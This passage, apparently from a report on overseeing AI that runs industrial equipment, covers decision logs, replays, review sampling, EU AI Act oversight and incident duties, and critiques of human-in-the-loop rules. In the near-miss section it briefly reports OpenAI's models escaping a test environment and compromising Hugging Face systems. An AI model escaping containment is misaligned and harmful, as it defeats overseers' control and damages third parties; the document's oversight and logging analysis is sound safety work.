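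The boundary depends partly on how a company describes its system. In Manheim and Homewood's example, an inspector at the end of an automated production line could be overseeing the line or part of it. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, offer a more practical test, which is whether the person can intervene before the decision takes effect. If the port holds a batch of new bookings until someone has read them, that person can stop a bad one, however long the reading takes. Once the bookings have gone out, the person can change only how the system behaves in future.

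Later review therefore suits frequent decisions where a single error does little harm. Suppose port software makes 6,000 decisions a day, 30 of them are wrong, and each wrong one delays a truck by ten minutes. With a monthly review and a week to fix the cause, the errors could continue for 37 days and delay trucks by a total of 185 hours. A weekly review would reduce this to 14 days and 70 hours. The port may be able to tolerate either delay. No review schedule would be acceptable for decisions where a single error could rupture a reactor.

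### What to record

CISA advises companies to log the AI's inputs and outputs with timestamps, and to give the AI its own identity in the logs so that nobody confuses its actions with those of a person or another machine. A reviewer needs more than this to work out why something went wrong. The table shows a possible record for one decision about the reactor's cooling water.

| Item | Example | What a reviewer can't tell without it |
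|---|---|---|
| Inputs as the AI received them | Outlet at 61°C, measured at 14:01:10 and received at 14:04:55 | Whether the AI reasoned badly or had bad data |
| Model version and settings | Version 3.2, with a digital fingerprint of the model file | Which model to test |
| Options considered | 46, 48 and 50 litres a minute, with the predicted temperature for each | Whether the AI had a better choice |
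| Limits in force | 45 to 55 litres a minute, changing by at most 2 per step | Whether someone had loosened a limit |
| Action sent | The AI asked for 46, and the plant's controller allowed 48 | Whether the AI or a safeguard produced a safe command |
| Equipment response | The valve reported 48, but a separate meter measured 43 | Whether the command or the valve was at fault |
| What the person saw and did | The screen displayed 61°C, and the person accepted after 4 seconds | Whether anyone really reviewed the decision |

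The recorded inputs must be the values that reached the AI, because the plant's main database may later correct or average them. In the example, the temperature was nearly four minutes old when it arrived. A database that kept only the time of measurement would not show this delay.

The company should separately record what the person's screen showed, because it may differ from both the AI's data and the actual state of the equipment. At Milford Haven, the control system showed a valve as open when it was shut. The company should also record when the AI decided to change nothing, since failing to act can be a mistake.

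Some systems can't supply every item. A reinforcement-learning controller may calculate a single setting without comparing alternatives, so there is no list of options to save. For language-model agents, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends keeping the complete input to the model, and logs from every model if the system uses several. At the port, the input would include the ship's message, the agent's instructions and whatever the optimiser returned.

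### Clocks, storage and tampering

Investigators often work out causes from the order of events, so every device needs to take its time from a common source. In the Spanish blackout, a transformer near Granada disconnected at 12:32:57, and a larger group of plants began to disconnect 19 seconds later. If those plants' clocks had been 20 seconds slow, the plants would have appeared to disconnect first. Clocks need to agree much more closely for an AI system that acts within a second than for one that acts every five minutes. Each device should also log when it last checked its clock and how far off the clock was.

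Storing decision records is cheap for most industrial controllers. If each decision involves 1,000 readings of 8 bytes, a system that acts every five minutes produces less than a gigabyte a year. The company can easily keep several years of records, which it needs to trace faults that appear only in summer or build up slowly. Video from a vehicle fleet takes far more space. For such cases, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* suggests keeping complete logs for a default period and extending it if an incident needs further investigation.

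The AI and the staff who run it should be able to add entries to the log but not change or delete them. A common way to reveal changes is to include in each entry a fingerprint calculated from the previous entry. If someone edits an entry, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. But if someone deletes the last hour of the log, the remaining fingerprints still match. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a proposal for logging AI agents, acknowledges that detecting such a deletion after an attacker has taken over the machine requires copies kept elsewhere. The company could send each entry immediately to a separate computer that accepts new entries and can't send anything back to the plant.

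A flight recorder's credibility depends on who controls it. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) points out that a manufacturer seals the aircraft's recorder and an independent investigator opens it, while an ordinary AI log is like a logbook that the crew writes. The paper proposes adding evidence from a secure chip, which the chip's maker vouches for and an outsider checks. This evidence could show that the approved software wrote the log, but not that any thermometer readings in it were right.

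These proposals are at an early stage. *Agent Flight Recorder* relied mainly on artificial workloads, plus five real records from a software-writing agent, and used simulated failures to test its value to investigators. An industrial version would also need to record how the equipment responded, preferably from sensors that the AI doesn't use.

### Why a replay is better evidence than an explanation

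After a bad decision, the easiest step is to ask the AI why it made it, and the answer can suggest things for an investigator to check. A language model will usually answer fluently, but it generates the answer afterwards, and may do so by a different process from the one that produced the decision. CISA calls it an open question whether even specialised explanation tools are adequate for operational technology.

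In a replay, engineers disconnect the same version of the model from the plant, give it the saved inputs, and see whether it makes the same decision. They can then change one input at a time. Suppose the AI cut the cooling when the outlet thermometer read 61°C but the true temperature was 78°C. If the model cuts the cooling in the replay with 61°C but not in the one with 78°C, the false reading caused the cut. If it cuts the cooling in both, the AI would have made the mistake even with a working thermometer.

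To replay a decision, engineers need everything that affected it, including any memory the model carries over from earlier readings. An optimiser that stops searching after 30 seconds may find a different plan on a faster computer, so engineers should also save how far the search had got. A language model's output can vary between runs, so engineers should replay its decisions many times. If the dangerous command appears in 7 of 100 runs, it was a recurring risk that a single replay would probably have missed.

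A replay tests the AI's decision but doesn't show how the plant would have responded to a different one. Engineers need a simulator for that, and simulators have their own weaknesses.

### How many decisions to check

The port's software makes 6,000 decisions a day, or 180,000 a month, which is too many for anyone to read. If 0.5% are wrong and a reviewer checks 600 of them at random, the reviewer has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.995⁶⁰⁰) of seeing at least one wrong decision. At five minutes each, the checks take 50 hours a month.

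This assumes that the reviewer recognises every error. A reviewer who recognises 60% of errors has an 84% chance of finding at least one, and would need about 1,000 checks to get back to 95%. A second reviewer can catch errors that the first missed through tiredness. But as Manheim and Homewood note, further review doesn't help if the reviewers don't understand enough to recognise the kind of failure involved.

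A reviewer who finds an error learns little about how common errors are. If they find 3 errors in 600 decisions, the measured rate is 0.5%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 1.5%.

Random checks are almost useless for finding rare, dangerous decisions. If 10 of a month's 180,000 decisions are dangerous, 600 random checks have only a 3% chance of including any of them. Raising that chance to 95% would take more than 46,000 checks.

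The company can instead select decisions with warning signs, such as those that a safety filter changed, that ran close to a limit, that used conflicting sensor readings, that a person reversed, or that came shortly before an alarm. Suppose 900 decisions meet these criteria, including 8 of the 10 dangerous ones. The table compares two ways to allocate 600 checks, again assuming that the reviewer recognises every error.

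| Choice of checks | Chance of finding at least one ordinary error | Chance of finding at least one dangerous decision |
|---|---|---|
| 600 at random | 95% | 3% |
| 300 at random and 300 from the 900 | At least 78% | 96% |

The random half is still necessary because it gives an unbiased estimate of the overall error rate and is the only half that could include the two dangerous decisions the rules missed. If random checks keep finding a kind of serious error that the rules don't cover, the company should add a rule for it.

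Reviewers should grade each decision before they learn its outcome. Otherwise, they may condemn a reasonable decision because it turned out badly, or approve a reckless one because nothing went wrong.

Manheim and Homewood suggest measuring supervision by multiplying coverage, detection and remediation. Here reviewers check 1 decision in 300 and recognise 60% of the errors they see. If they correct 80% of those, review fixes 0.16% of all errors, or between one and two of the month's 900 wrong decisions. Later review is therefore a poor way to repair individual decisions. It is useful when one discovery leads to a change that prevents hundreds of similar errors, so the company should also track how many findings led to a change and whether the same error came back.

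### Investigating an accident

After an accident, the company should save the evidence that will disappear first. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) proposes an order of volatility for AI systems, a ranking of evidence by how quickly it is lost. The ranking covers the running program's state, the text a language model is working from, logs, the documents the system can search, the model files and the history of its training. Restarting the software can erase the running state within seconds, and automatic retraining can replace the model overnight. Staff need a written procedure for switching to the fallback, stopping retraining and copying the AI's state before anyone restarts it. Making the equipment safe still comes first, even if that destroys evidence.

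If the model runs on the supplier's computers, the operating company may see only the model's inputs and outputs. Two of the unsolved problems Dehghantanha and Homayoun list are preserving evidence from such systems and proving which model version was running. A contract can at least require the supplier to keep each model version for as long as the company keeps its logs.

Investigators using this evidence can miss causes if they stop after finding that the model performed as trained. In the Merrimack Valley investigation described earlier, the NTSB found that the pressure regulators had worked, but it also examined the work instructions and the design of the network.

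Evidence from outside the company's systems, such as the residents' emergency calls in the Enbridge case, is particularly useful when the AI, the screens and the log all depend on the same sensors.

Independent investigators can also pursue questions a company has left unanswered, such as how much of Waymo's backlog in San Francisco came from poor sorting. For a serious accident, the lead investigator shouldn't come from the supplier or the team that introduced the system.

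### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically. Suppliers and operating companies must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. Six months is too short for a plant whose AI makes mistakes only in heat waves, because the records from July could be gone by February.

The logging duties don't apply yet. A July 2026 amendment, published on EUR-Lex, postponed them:

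| System | When logging duties apply |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses that the Act lists, including some in critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in certain regulated products, such as lifts | 2 August 2028 |
| AI safety components in machinery | Through separate machinery rules, due to apply by 2 August 2028 |

The EU AI Act generally covers a system in service before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems for public authorities have a 2030 deadline. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to count on another postponement, because the new dates are fixed and don't depend on technical standards being ready.

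The Act also requires suppliers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. The Gazeta Prawna newspaper article *Firma wykryła groźny błąd AI*, published in Poland, lists the harms that count: death or serious injury, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious damage to property or the environment. Harm also counts if the AI causes it indirectly, for example by giving bad advice that a person follows.

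Under the rule, set out in full in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, the supplier must report as soon as it establishes that the AI caused or probably caused the incident, and no later than 15 days after it or the operating company learns of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A supplier that doesn't yet know enough can send an incomplete report first. After reporting, the supplier must investigate, assess the risk and correct the problem. It must tell the authorities before altering the AI in a way that could affect later study of the causes, a requirement that a company retraining its model every night could easily break by accident.

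The reporting duty has formally applied since 2 August 2026, according to the amended timetable in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. But the rules that define a high-risk system have been postponed, so the duty probably has little practical effect before December 2027. The wording is also open to dispute. A 16-hour blackout is serious, but a supplier could argue that it wasn't irreversible. The European Commission issued draft guidance in 2025 to clarify the definitions, along with a reporting template.

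### Whether anyone reports near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but didn't, such as an AI command that would have overheated the reactor if the safety system hadn't tripped. Near misses are more common than accidents, so they offer more chances to learn. The AI Act's duty doesn't cover them, because it applies only after one of the listed harms has occurred.

No public scheme appears to collect near misses specifically from AI in industrial control. General safety rules in some countries require companies to report certain dangerous events even if nobody is hurt, but a report of a gas release may not mention that an AI chose the pressure. Reporting is further along for companies that develop AI models. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the AI company Hugging Face's systems, and OpenAI informed the EU's AI Office. Even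 so, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026), by Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch, warns that future incidents may not be reportable.

Companies have reasons not to report accidents, since a report can attract regulators, lawsuits and bad publicity. Manheim and Homewood add that a firm may avoid looking hard for failures. They consider the value of warning others a strong argument against letting companies keep accidents secret.

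An operating company can start with its own near-miss reporting scheme. Near misses could include every safety trip the AI causes, every dangerous command a filter blocks and every dangerous recommendation a reviewer stops. Staff need to be able to report these without fear of punishment. If the supplier has sold the same model to 20 plants, a near miss at one is a warning for the other 19, so each contract should require the supplier to pass such warnings on, without naming the plant if necessary.

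## What regulators require of human oversight

Few laws specify how people at an operating company must supervise an AI system that runs physical equipment, and most of the detailed guidance is voluntary. The EU's AI Act sets the most specific binding duties, but they don't start until December 2027, and many plants and ports will not be covered. For now, companies are mainly subject to general safety law, which requires sites to be safe but includes few rules about who approves each decision.

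### Voluntary guidance for industry

In December 2025, CISA and agencies from six other countries (Australia, Britain, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand) published joint guidance on AI in operational technology. They advise companies to limit how far AI actively controls equipment without a "human in the loop". The guidance uses that phrase more loosely than people often do when they mean prior approval. For example, when an AI is changing the control logic itself, the agencies suggest using safety thresholds or readings from other sensors to bring in a person at certain points. The AI could then act alone until a reading crosses a threshold.

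The agencies distinguish between AI systems that recommend actions and systems that carry them out. A company can put recommendations through the process it already uses to approve changes, so an AI's proposal for a new setpoint gets the same checks as an engineer's. The agencies urge caution with systems that control equipment directly because "problems can escalate before operators become aware of them". They also advise against letting language models make safety decisions.

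The guidance gives safety and latency (delay) as its two reasons for limiting AI control. An AI system may be too slow for equipment with strict timing requirements, and adding a person makes the delay worse because people are usually even slower. When an AI is too slow, fast decisions are better left to conventional controllers.

Because the guidance uses "limit" rather than "forbid", a site like Yokkaichi, with narrow limits, working alarms and a switch back to conventional control, could probably follow it without anyone approving each valve movement. NSA (2025), the US security agency that helped write the guidance, announced it with a narrower recommendation, to include a person in "critical decisions". Neither version is binding, and the guidance states that any action a company takes under it is voluntary. A customer could still make parts of it binding on a supplier by writing them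 into a contract.

In its white paper on AI in real-time operations, NERC similarly advises North American grid companies that the control-room operator should have the final input. ERCOT likewise describes its own tools as a source of recommendations that help staff decide faster.

"Final input" could mean that a person approves every action, or only that a person can always override the system. The difference matters for tasks like activating reserve power, where Swissgrid's staff had no time to use the advice they received. An autopilot like Swissgrid's would not comply under the first reading but could under the second.

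One of NERC's binding reliability standards requires grid companies to staff their real-time control positions with people who hold a NERC certificate. The standard wasn't written with AI in mind, but a company that replaced those people with software would presumably violate it.

### Which systems the EU AI Act covers

The AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems. An AI system can be high-risk because the Act lists its use, or because it is a safety component of a product, such as a lift, that other EU safety laws cover. Under the Act, the supplier is the "provider" and the company operating the system is the "deployer".

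The listed uses include safety components in critical infrastructure, but only in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Chemical production and the scheduling of ships and cranes aren't on the list, so the reactor and the port from earlier sections would mostly fall outside this category. Some of their equipment might still come under product law.

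*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the European Union amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, changed the meaning of "safety component" in July 2026. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Systems used only for non-safety aspects of performance, efficiency or automation don't qualify, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

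On a plain reading, an AI that adjusts the pressure in a town's gas pipes is a safety component, even if its purpose is to save energy, because its failure could be dangerous. Too much pressure in gas pipes caused the explosions and fires in the Merrimack Valley.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) make this less certain. For critical infrastructure, the draft excludes systems that optimise cost or efficiency and don't themselves directly protect the infrastructure. But according to Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), another part of the same package includes software that improves combustion efficiency in a household gas appliance, because a failure could cause an explosion or carbon monoxide poisoning.

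The European Commission published its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) in May, before the EU adopted the final amendment. The guidelines aren't binding, and they state that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A company whose energy-saving AI could cause a serious accident should probably plan as if the duties apply.

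The draft's examples show where the Commission would draw the line:

| AI system | High-risk? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusts traffic lights to live traffic | Yes | It directly affects road safety |
| Analyses traffic flow but changes nothing | No | It informs people and doesn't directly protect anyone |
| Measures pressure in a drinking-water network | Yes | It monitors the safety of the supply |
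| Controls fire alarms in a cloud-computing centre | Yes | It protects people and the building |
| Predicts the load on a data network | No | It improves service |
| Translates between a control centre and drivers | Yes | Safe transport depends on them understanding each other |

Maintenance software is harder to classify. The draft's general list includes systems that detect worn parts if skipping the repair could directly endanger people, but its road-traffic examples exclude predictive maintenance when it is only one of several precautions. The difference seems to be whether something else would prevent the harm, and the Commission says assessors should take backup systems into account.

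This gives companies a reason to install independent protection, but also to claim that a backup is independent when nobody has checked. A company that uses a backup to argue that its AI isn't high-risk should have tested how the AI and the backup respond to a shared fault, such as the failure of a sensor that both rely on.

Under the draft, an AI safety component in critical infrastructure is high-risk only if a national government has designated the company using it as a critical entity under a separate EU law on resilience. Two water companies could therefore run the same software, and only the designated one would have to meet the oversight duties. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, calls this a "narrow gateway".

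A designated company can require a compliant system in its contract without revealing its status to the supplier. The supplier needs to know about this requirement early, because adding an override or a safe stop to a finished product may mean redesigning it.

A supplier can't take a system out of the high-risk category, and so avoid the duties, by making someone click "approve" before the AI changes the gas pressure, because the system's purpose is still the same. The person's role matters to the classification only as evidence that the AI performs a minor task, such as preparing information for someone else's assessment.

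Splitting a system into parts doesn't avoid high-risk classification either. If a language-model agent reads outage reports and passes them to an optimiser that switches power lines, the Commission would assess the two as one system when their combined purpose is high-risk.

### What the Act requires of the supplier

*Article 14* of the EU AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, level of autonomy and setting. The supplier can build them into the product, specify measures for the operating company to carry out, or do both.

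The EU chose not to require a person to approve each decision an AI makes in a power grid or water network. Article 14 of its AI Act does set such a rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, where two people must usually confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

The supplier must enable the people overseeing the system to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The right-hand column below lists ways a company could test each one for the AI that sets gas pressure. The Act doesn't prescribe these tests.

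| What the person must be able to do | A possible test |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it behaves abnormally | The person names the conditions in which the AI mustn't run, such as work on a gas main, and finds inserted faults |
| Stay aware of the tendency to rely on the AI too much | The person rejects false recommendations that look plausible |
| Interpret the output correctly | The person explains what several past pressure changes were for, and engineers check the answers by replaying the decisions |
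| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | The person overrides a command, and a colleague times how long the pressure takes to return to normal |
| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | The person stops the AI, and engineers check that the pressure stays safe without it |

The last two abilities depend on equipment as well as software. If operators cannot close the valves from the control room, as in the Merrimack Valley case, even a working stop button on an AI would not stop the gas.

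The Act sets no time limit for any of this. In the reactor example, the person can override the AI, but the override takes effect 90 seconds too late. A supplier could describe that arrangement accurately and appear to meet most of the article's requirements. The strongest objection would be that the Act requires people to be able to oversee the system "effectively", but it isn't clear how a regulator would measure effectiveness.

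### What the Act requires of the operating company

Under *Article 26*, on the same European Commission site, the operating company must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must follow the supplier's instructions and monitor how the system performs. If it controls the input data, it must make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. Employers must tell affected workers and their representatives before they start using a high-risk system at work. (The company also has to keep logs and report serious incidents, as the previous section explained.)

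If the company has reason to think that using the AI as instructed could present a risk, it must suspend the system and promptly inform the supplier and the authorities. In practice, this means the company needs another way to operate. If it can't run its gas network without the AI, it has to either break the rule or cut off its customers.

"Authority" should mean that the person on shift can stop the AI without phoning to ask permission, as control-room operators at Yokkaichi did. "Support" should include enough colleagues to handle a busy day. Even a well-trained reviewer who faces 400 requests in ten minutes doesn't have enough support.

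The Act lets the company organise its staff as it likes. This suits an industry where one control room may have two people and another may have twenty. It also means nobody has defined how many systems one person may oversee or how long a monitoring shift may last.

In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier criticise the Act for dividing responsibility for automation bias unevenly between suppliers and operating companies. The supplier must enable people to stay aware of the bias, but the operating company decides how many alarms a person handles, how long they work and whether managers complain when they stop production. Article 26, which sets out the operating company's duties, doesn't mention the bias. Awareness is also a weak remedy, since the bias affected even experienced radiologists.

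### When the EU duties start

Like the logging duties, the oversight duties start in December 2027 for critical infrastructure and in August 2028 for regulated products. The EU postponed them from August 2026 and August 2027, respectively, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Once the duties apply, companies that break them can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

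Many systems may remain exempt from Article 14 for much longer. The European Union has now explained that the exemption for systems already in use covers every unit of the same type and model, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A supplier that lawfully installs one pressure controller in November 2027 can keep selling identical units in 2029 without meeting the article's requirements.

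This exemption avoids making companies replace working equipment, but it also gives suppliers a reason to leave old designs unchanged. A supplier that adds a better override might lose the exemption if the change counts as significant. It is less clear whether the exemption still applies when an engineer only retrains the model. Retraining can change a controller's behavior more than a new screen would, so a buyer should ask the supplier in writing how it interprets the rule.

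A broader duty, covering staff AI literacy, has applied since February 2025 to companies that supply or use AI of any kind in the EU. The July amendment weakened it, so companies must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI but don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. A short course might satisfy this rule without showing that a control-room operator can recognise a bad command.

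### Machinery

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which replaces an older directive, is due to apply from January 2027, almost a year before the first of the AI Act's oversight duties. It mainly places duties on machine manufacturers. A port would come across it when buying an automated container carrier, for example.

Under the regulation, a control system that changes its own behaviour as it learns must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. A mobile machine that drives itself must also have a supervisory function that lets a person monitor it remotely, stop or restart it, or move it to a safe place.

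Under these rules, the machine may make its own routine decisions. At the port, nobody would have to approve each turn of the container carrier. The boundary on its movements has to work even when the supervisor isn't watching, and the supervisor mainly deals with problems the boundary can't handle, such as a carrier that has stopped across a fire road.

The July amendment took most AI safety components in machinery out of the AI Act's procedures. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Manufacturers will therefore follow the new machinery rules without those requirements for about a year and a half.

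The planned additions have to reflect the AI Act's design requirements, including human oversight, and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports. A manufacturer will therefore have to build a machine that people can oversee, but the amendment doesn't carry over the operating company's duty under Article 26 to assign someone with the competence, authority and support to oversee it. Workplace safety law will presumably fill some of this gap, and the company can also set the same conditions for itself.

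### Montana's shutdown rule and what replaced it

Montana considered a much more direct rule in Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025). As introduced, the bill required any company that let AI control critical infrastructure to be able to disable the AI and return to human control within a reasonable time. The company also had to consider what a full shutdown might disrupt. Every year it had to review and test a plan for running the facility without the AI.

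The bill was short but covered several things that Article 14 leaves open. It would have required a company to show that it could keep operating after stopping the AI, so a stop button alone wouldn't have been enough. An annual test would have revealed whether staff had forgotten how to use a control panel. The bill didn't define a "reasonable" time, but a company could have worked one out from how long a fault takes to cause harm.

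Legislators removed the requirement before the governor signed the bill on 16 April 2025. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) requires the company only to write a reasonable risk management policy that takes account of a recognised framework. The company writes this policy after deploying the system, and the act sets no deadline. A plan written under federal requirements is enough. The act does not require a test, an override or a fallback.

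It is unclear which industrial systems the act covers. The duty applies to AI that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision", but the act doesn't define that term. Other American AI bills have used it for decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or a job, so a company could argue that opening a valve doesn't count. The act also cites an international standard, "ISO/IEC 4200", apparently a misprint for ISO/IEC 42001.

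The main purpose of Montana's act is to protect the right to own and use computing technology from government restrictions, which helps explain the change. The original bill listed the ability to shut down AI-controlled infrastructure among the compelling public interests that could justify a restriction. The final act instead lists the existence of a risk management policy. A company in Montana would do better to follow the original bill's text on shutdown.

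### Britain, Singapore and China

Britain has no equivalent of Article 14 for industrial AI. HSE applies ordinary health and safety law, under which employers must reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". In 2025 the energy regulator, Ofgem, published guidance on the ethical use of AI, which offers good practice but doesn't create new duties.

The older law may be more demanding than it looks. Even without a rule about AI, an HSE inspector can ask why a company relies on someone who needs 13.5 minutes when only 12 are available. If an automatic trip would be affordable and effective, the company would struggle to justify leaving it out. However, this approach gives companies less specific advice beforehand, and an inspector may not ask until after an accident.

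Singapore's 2026 framework for AI agents is voluntary and covers every industry. It advises companies to restrict an agent's tools and permissions first, and then to decide when a person must approve an action, especially one that is hard to reverse. At a port, an agent might rearrange truck bookings freely but need approval before it releases a train. This approach is close to sorting decisions by time and reversibility, although a port would still have to calculate the times itself. The framework also warns that people may approve too readily and advises companies to check whether their oversight works.

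In 2011, before the current interest in AI, China issued rules for major chemical hazards that required the most dangerous installations handling toxic gases, liquefied gases or highly toxic liquids to have an independent safety instrumented system. The requirement applied whether a person or a computer normally ran the process, so the system had to be ready for mistakes by either.

### The case against requiring human oversight

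The legal scholar Ben Green made the best-known argument against such rules in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green examined 41 policies that called for people to oversee government algorithms. Some banned fully automated decisions, some let people overrule the algorithm, and some required human involvement to be "meaningful".

Green first cites evidence that people generally can't provide the oversight these policies expect. They defer to an algorithm's bad advice, reject its good advice and can't reliably tell the two apart. Green then argues that the policies also do harm by making flawed algorithms seem acceptable. An agency can answer a complaint about an algorithm by saying that a person makes the final decision. If the decision turns out badly, the agency can blame that person, even though its managers chose the algorithm and a supplier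 built it.

The policies Green studied concerned decisions about people, such as those in courts and welfare offices, but the same thing could happen in a chemical plant. In the earlier protection calculation, counting on a person who couldn't act in time made the reactor look ten times safer than it was. Managers who believe that figure may decide they don't need a relief valve, in which case requiring a person would have made the plant less safe.

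Green proposes requiring an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that people can oversee it in the way the agency plans. The public would be able to review that justification before the agency goes ahead. The evidence is easier to get in a plant than in a court, because engineers can insert a false temperature reading and see whether anyone notices, while nobody can be certain whether a defendant refused bail would have committed a crime.

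### Why compliance is hard to test

An inspector can easily check that a stop button exists, that staff attended a course and that someone approved each recommendation, but these checks reveal little about whether staff catch the AI's mistakes.

Suppose an AI makes 1,000 recommendations a month, and 5 of them are wrong. The numbers are invented, but they show how similar good and useless oversight can look in an approval log:

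| What the reviewer does | Share accepted | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100% | 5 |
| Stops 4 of the errors and 1 good recommendation | 99.5% | 1 |
| Rejects 5 recommendations at random | 99.5% | Usually 5 |

No one can tell from the log whether a reviewer is judging recommendations carefully or rejecting them at random. A regulator that required a minimum number of rejections would make this worse, because reviewers could meet the target without reading the recommendations.

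Ten inserted faults would be enough to tell the two reviewers apart, because the careful one would stop about eight and the random one would probably stop none. A precise measurement would take many more faults, but an inspector who only wants to know whether a person is checking could get a useful answer from a single shift in a simulator.

Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 sets a minimum share of errors that the reviewer must catch, and a single minimum for every industry would make little sense. Missing one error in five might be acceptable for truck bookings but not for gas pressure. A regulator could instead require the company to state what share of errors it relies on the reviewer to catch in its safety case, and to support that figure with test results. If the company relies on nine in ten and the tests show six in ten, it would have to improve the review or add another safeguard.

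A supplier can test its design before the sale, but it can't test how a future customer's staff will work with it. The operating company therefore has to repeat the test with its own staff, alarms and workload. CISA also points out that international technical standards for AI mostly assume office computing. An assessor following one of these might check the software thoroughly but not check how long a valve takes to close.

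### What human authority still provides

Even if people often miss errors, there are reasons to keep someone in charge. CISA argues that staff contribute context, help detect errors, and stay trained for emergencies by taking part in decisions. A person who has authority can also be answerable for using it. (Who should pay or take the blame when something goes wrong is a separate matter.)

Context is the most convincing of these reasons. Someone who knew about the pipe work in Merrimack Valley, Massachusetts, and understood the sensing lines could have stopped it, even though no instrument showed a problem beforehand. An AI has information about a repair only if someone has entered it in the data. But context helps only if it reaches the person with authority, which didn't happen in Merrimack Valley.

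The need to preserve operators' skill is a stronger reason to require manual shifts and takeover drills than to require approvals, because clicking "approve" gives a person little practice in running a reactor. A regulator that wants to preserve skill should ask for drill results rather than approval records.

Whether someone should have to answer for a decision also depends on what they could do about it. It is reasonable to ask a shift manager why the port sent its crane crew home if the manager had an hour to consider it and could have refused, but not to make the same manager answer for one of 2,000 decisions that took effect within seconds. The managers who chose the limits, staffing and fallback had more time and more control over the result, so they should have to explain those choices.

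These replies defend human authority over the system more than human review of each decision, so they don't refute Green's evidence. A company can give people the power to set limits, stop the AI and run the process without it, while accepting that those people will miss many individual errors. Human approval in advance is still worthwhile for decisions that can wait, provided the company has tested the people who approve them.

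### Where the rules accept automatic safeguards

Several of these rules allow automatic protection in place of a person's approval. Article 14 of the AI Act lets suppliers build oversight measures into the system, and it treats human oversight as especially important for risks that remain after other safeguards. The Act's article on accuracy and robustness also mentions backup and fail-safe plans. The EU therefore doesn't expect a person to be the only protection against faults.

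CISA's advice to set thresholds for returning control to a conventional system also allows software to make the switch without waiting for a person. A person can then decide when the AI may resume. This is one way to follow the advice about keeping a human in the loop when the control loop is too fast for a human.

Some older safety rules go further and require automation. ONR's 30-minute principle does this for nuclear safety systems, and NERC's standards call for automatic schemes that disconnect some customers when the grid's frequency falls too far. In both cases, the rule-makers decided that people would be too slow to respond and instead had them design, set and test the protection beforehand.

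A company that uses automatic protection still has other duties. If the AI Act covers its system, the company must assign competent people to oversee the AI and let them override it, even if an automatic trip would act first in most emergencies. The company must also be able to explain why it chose one safeguard over another.

The company can do this by adding two columns to the table in which it sorted its decisions, one for the rule that applies and one for the evidence. For a cut in the reactor's cooling, which needs both prior approval and an automatic trip, the evidence would be the reviewer's results on inserted faults and the latest test of the trip. An inspector can check both, unlike an entry that says only "human in the loop".

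## Deciding who is responsible when a decision causes harm

Suppose the AI system cuts the reactor's cooling because of a faulty thermometer, and the reactor overheats. In the earlier calculation, the control-room operator needed 13.5 minutes and had 12, so the reactor would have overheated even if they had done everything right. A hurried investigator could still blame the operator and look no further, because the log shows that an alarm sounded, that the operator had a button to switch the AI off, and that nobody pressed it in time. Other people had months to choose the thermometer, the limits on the AI and the number of staff on shift.

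A company should decide before an accident who is responsible for each of these choices. Being responsible can mean having a duty to prevent the harm, deserving blame for it, facing prosecution or having to pay, and these may fall to different people. An insurer, for example, may pay for an accident it did nothing to cause.

### Why blame falls on the nearest person

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the person nearest the controls of an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation. The title compares that person to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

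One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a key tank, so staff inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Two weeks later, a newspaper blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline. The staff had made the accident worse, but plant managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started it and had chosen not to shut the reactor down.

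Rules can place the blame on the human operator. In aviation, Elish writes, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails, the only fault on record is the pilot's. A supplier of industrial AI could similarly argue that its system worked because it announced its action and gave the control-room operator ten seconds to veto it.

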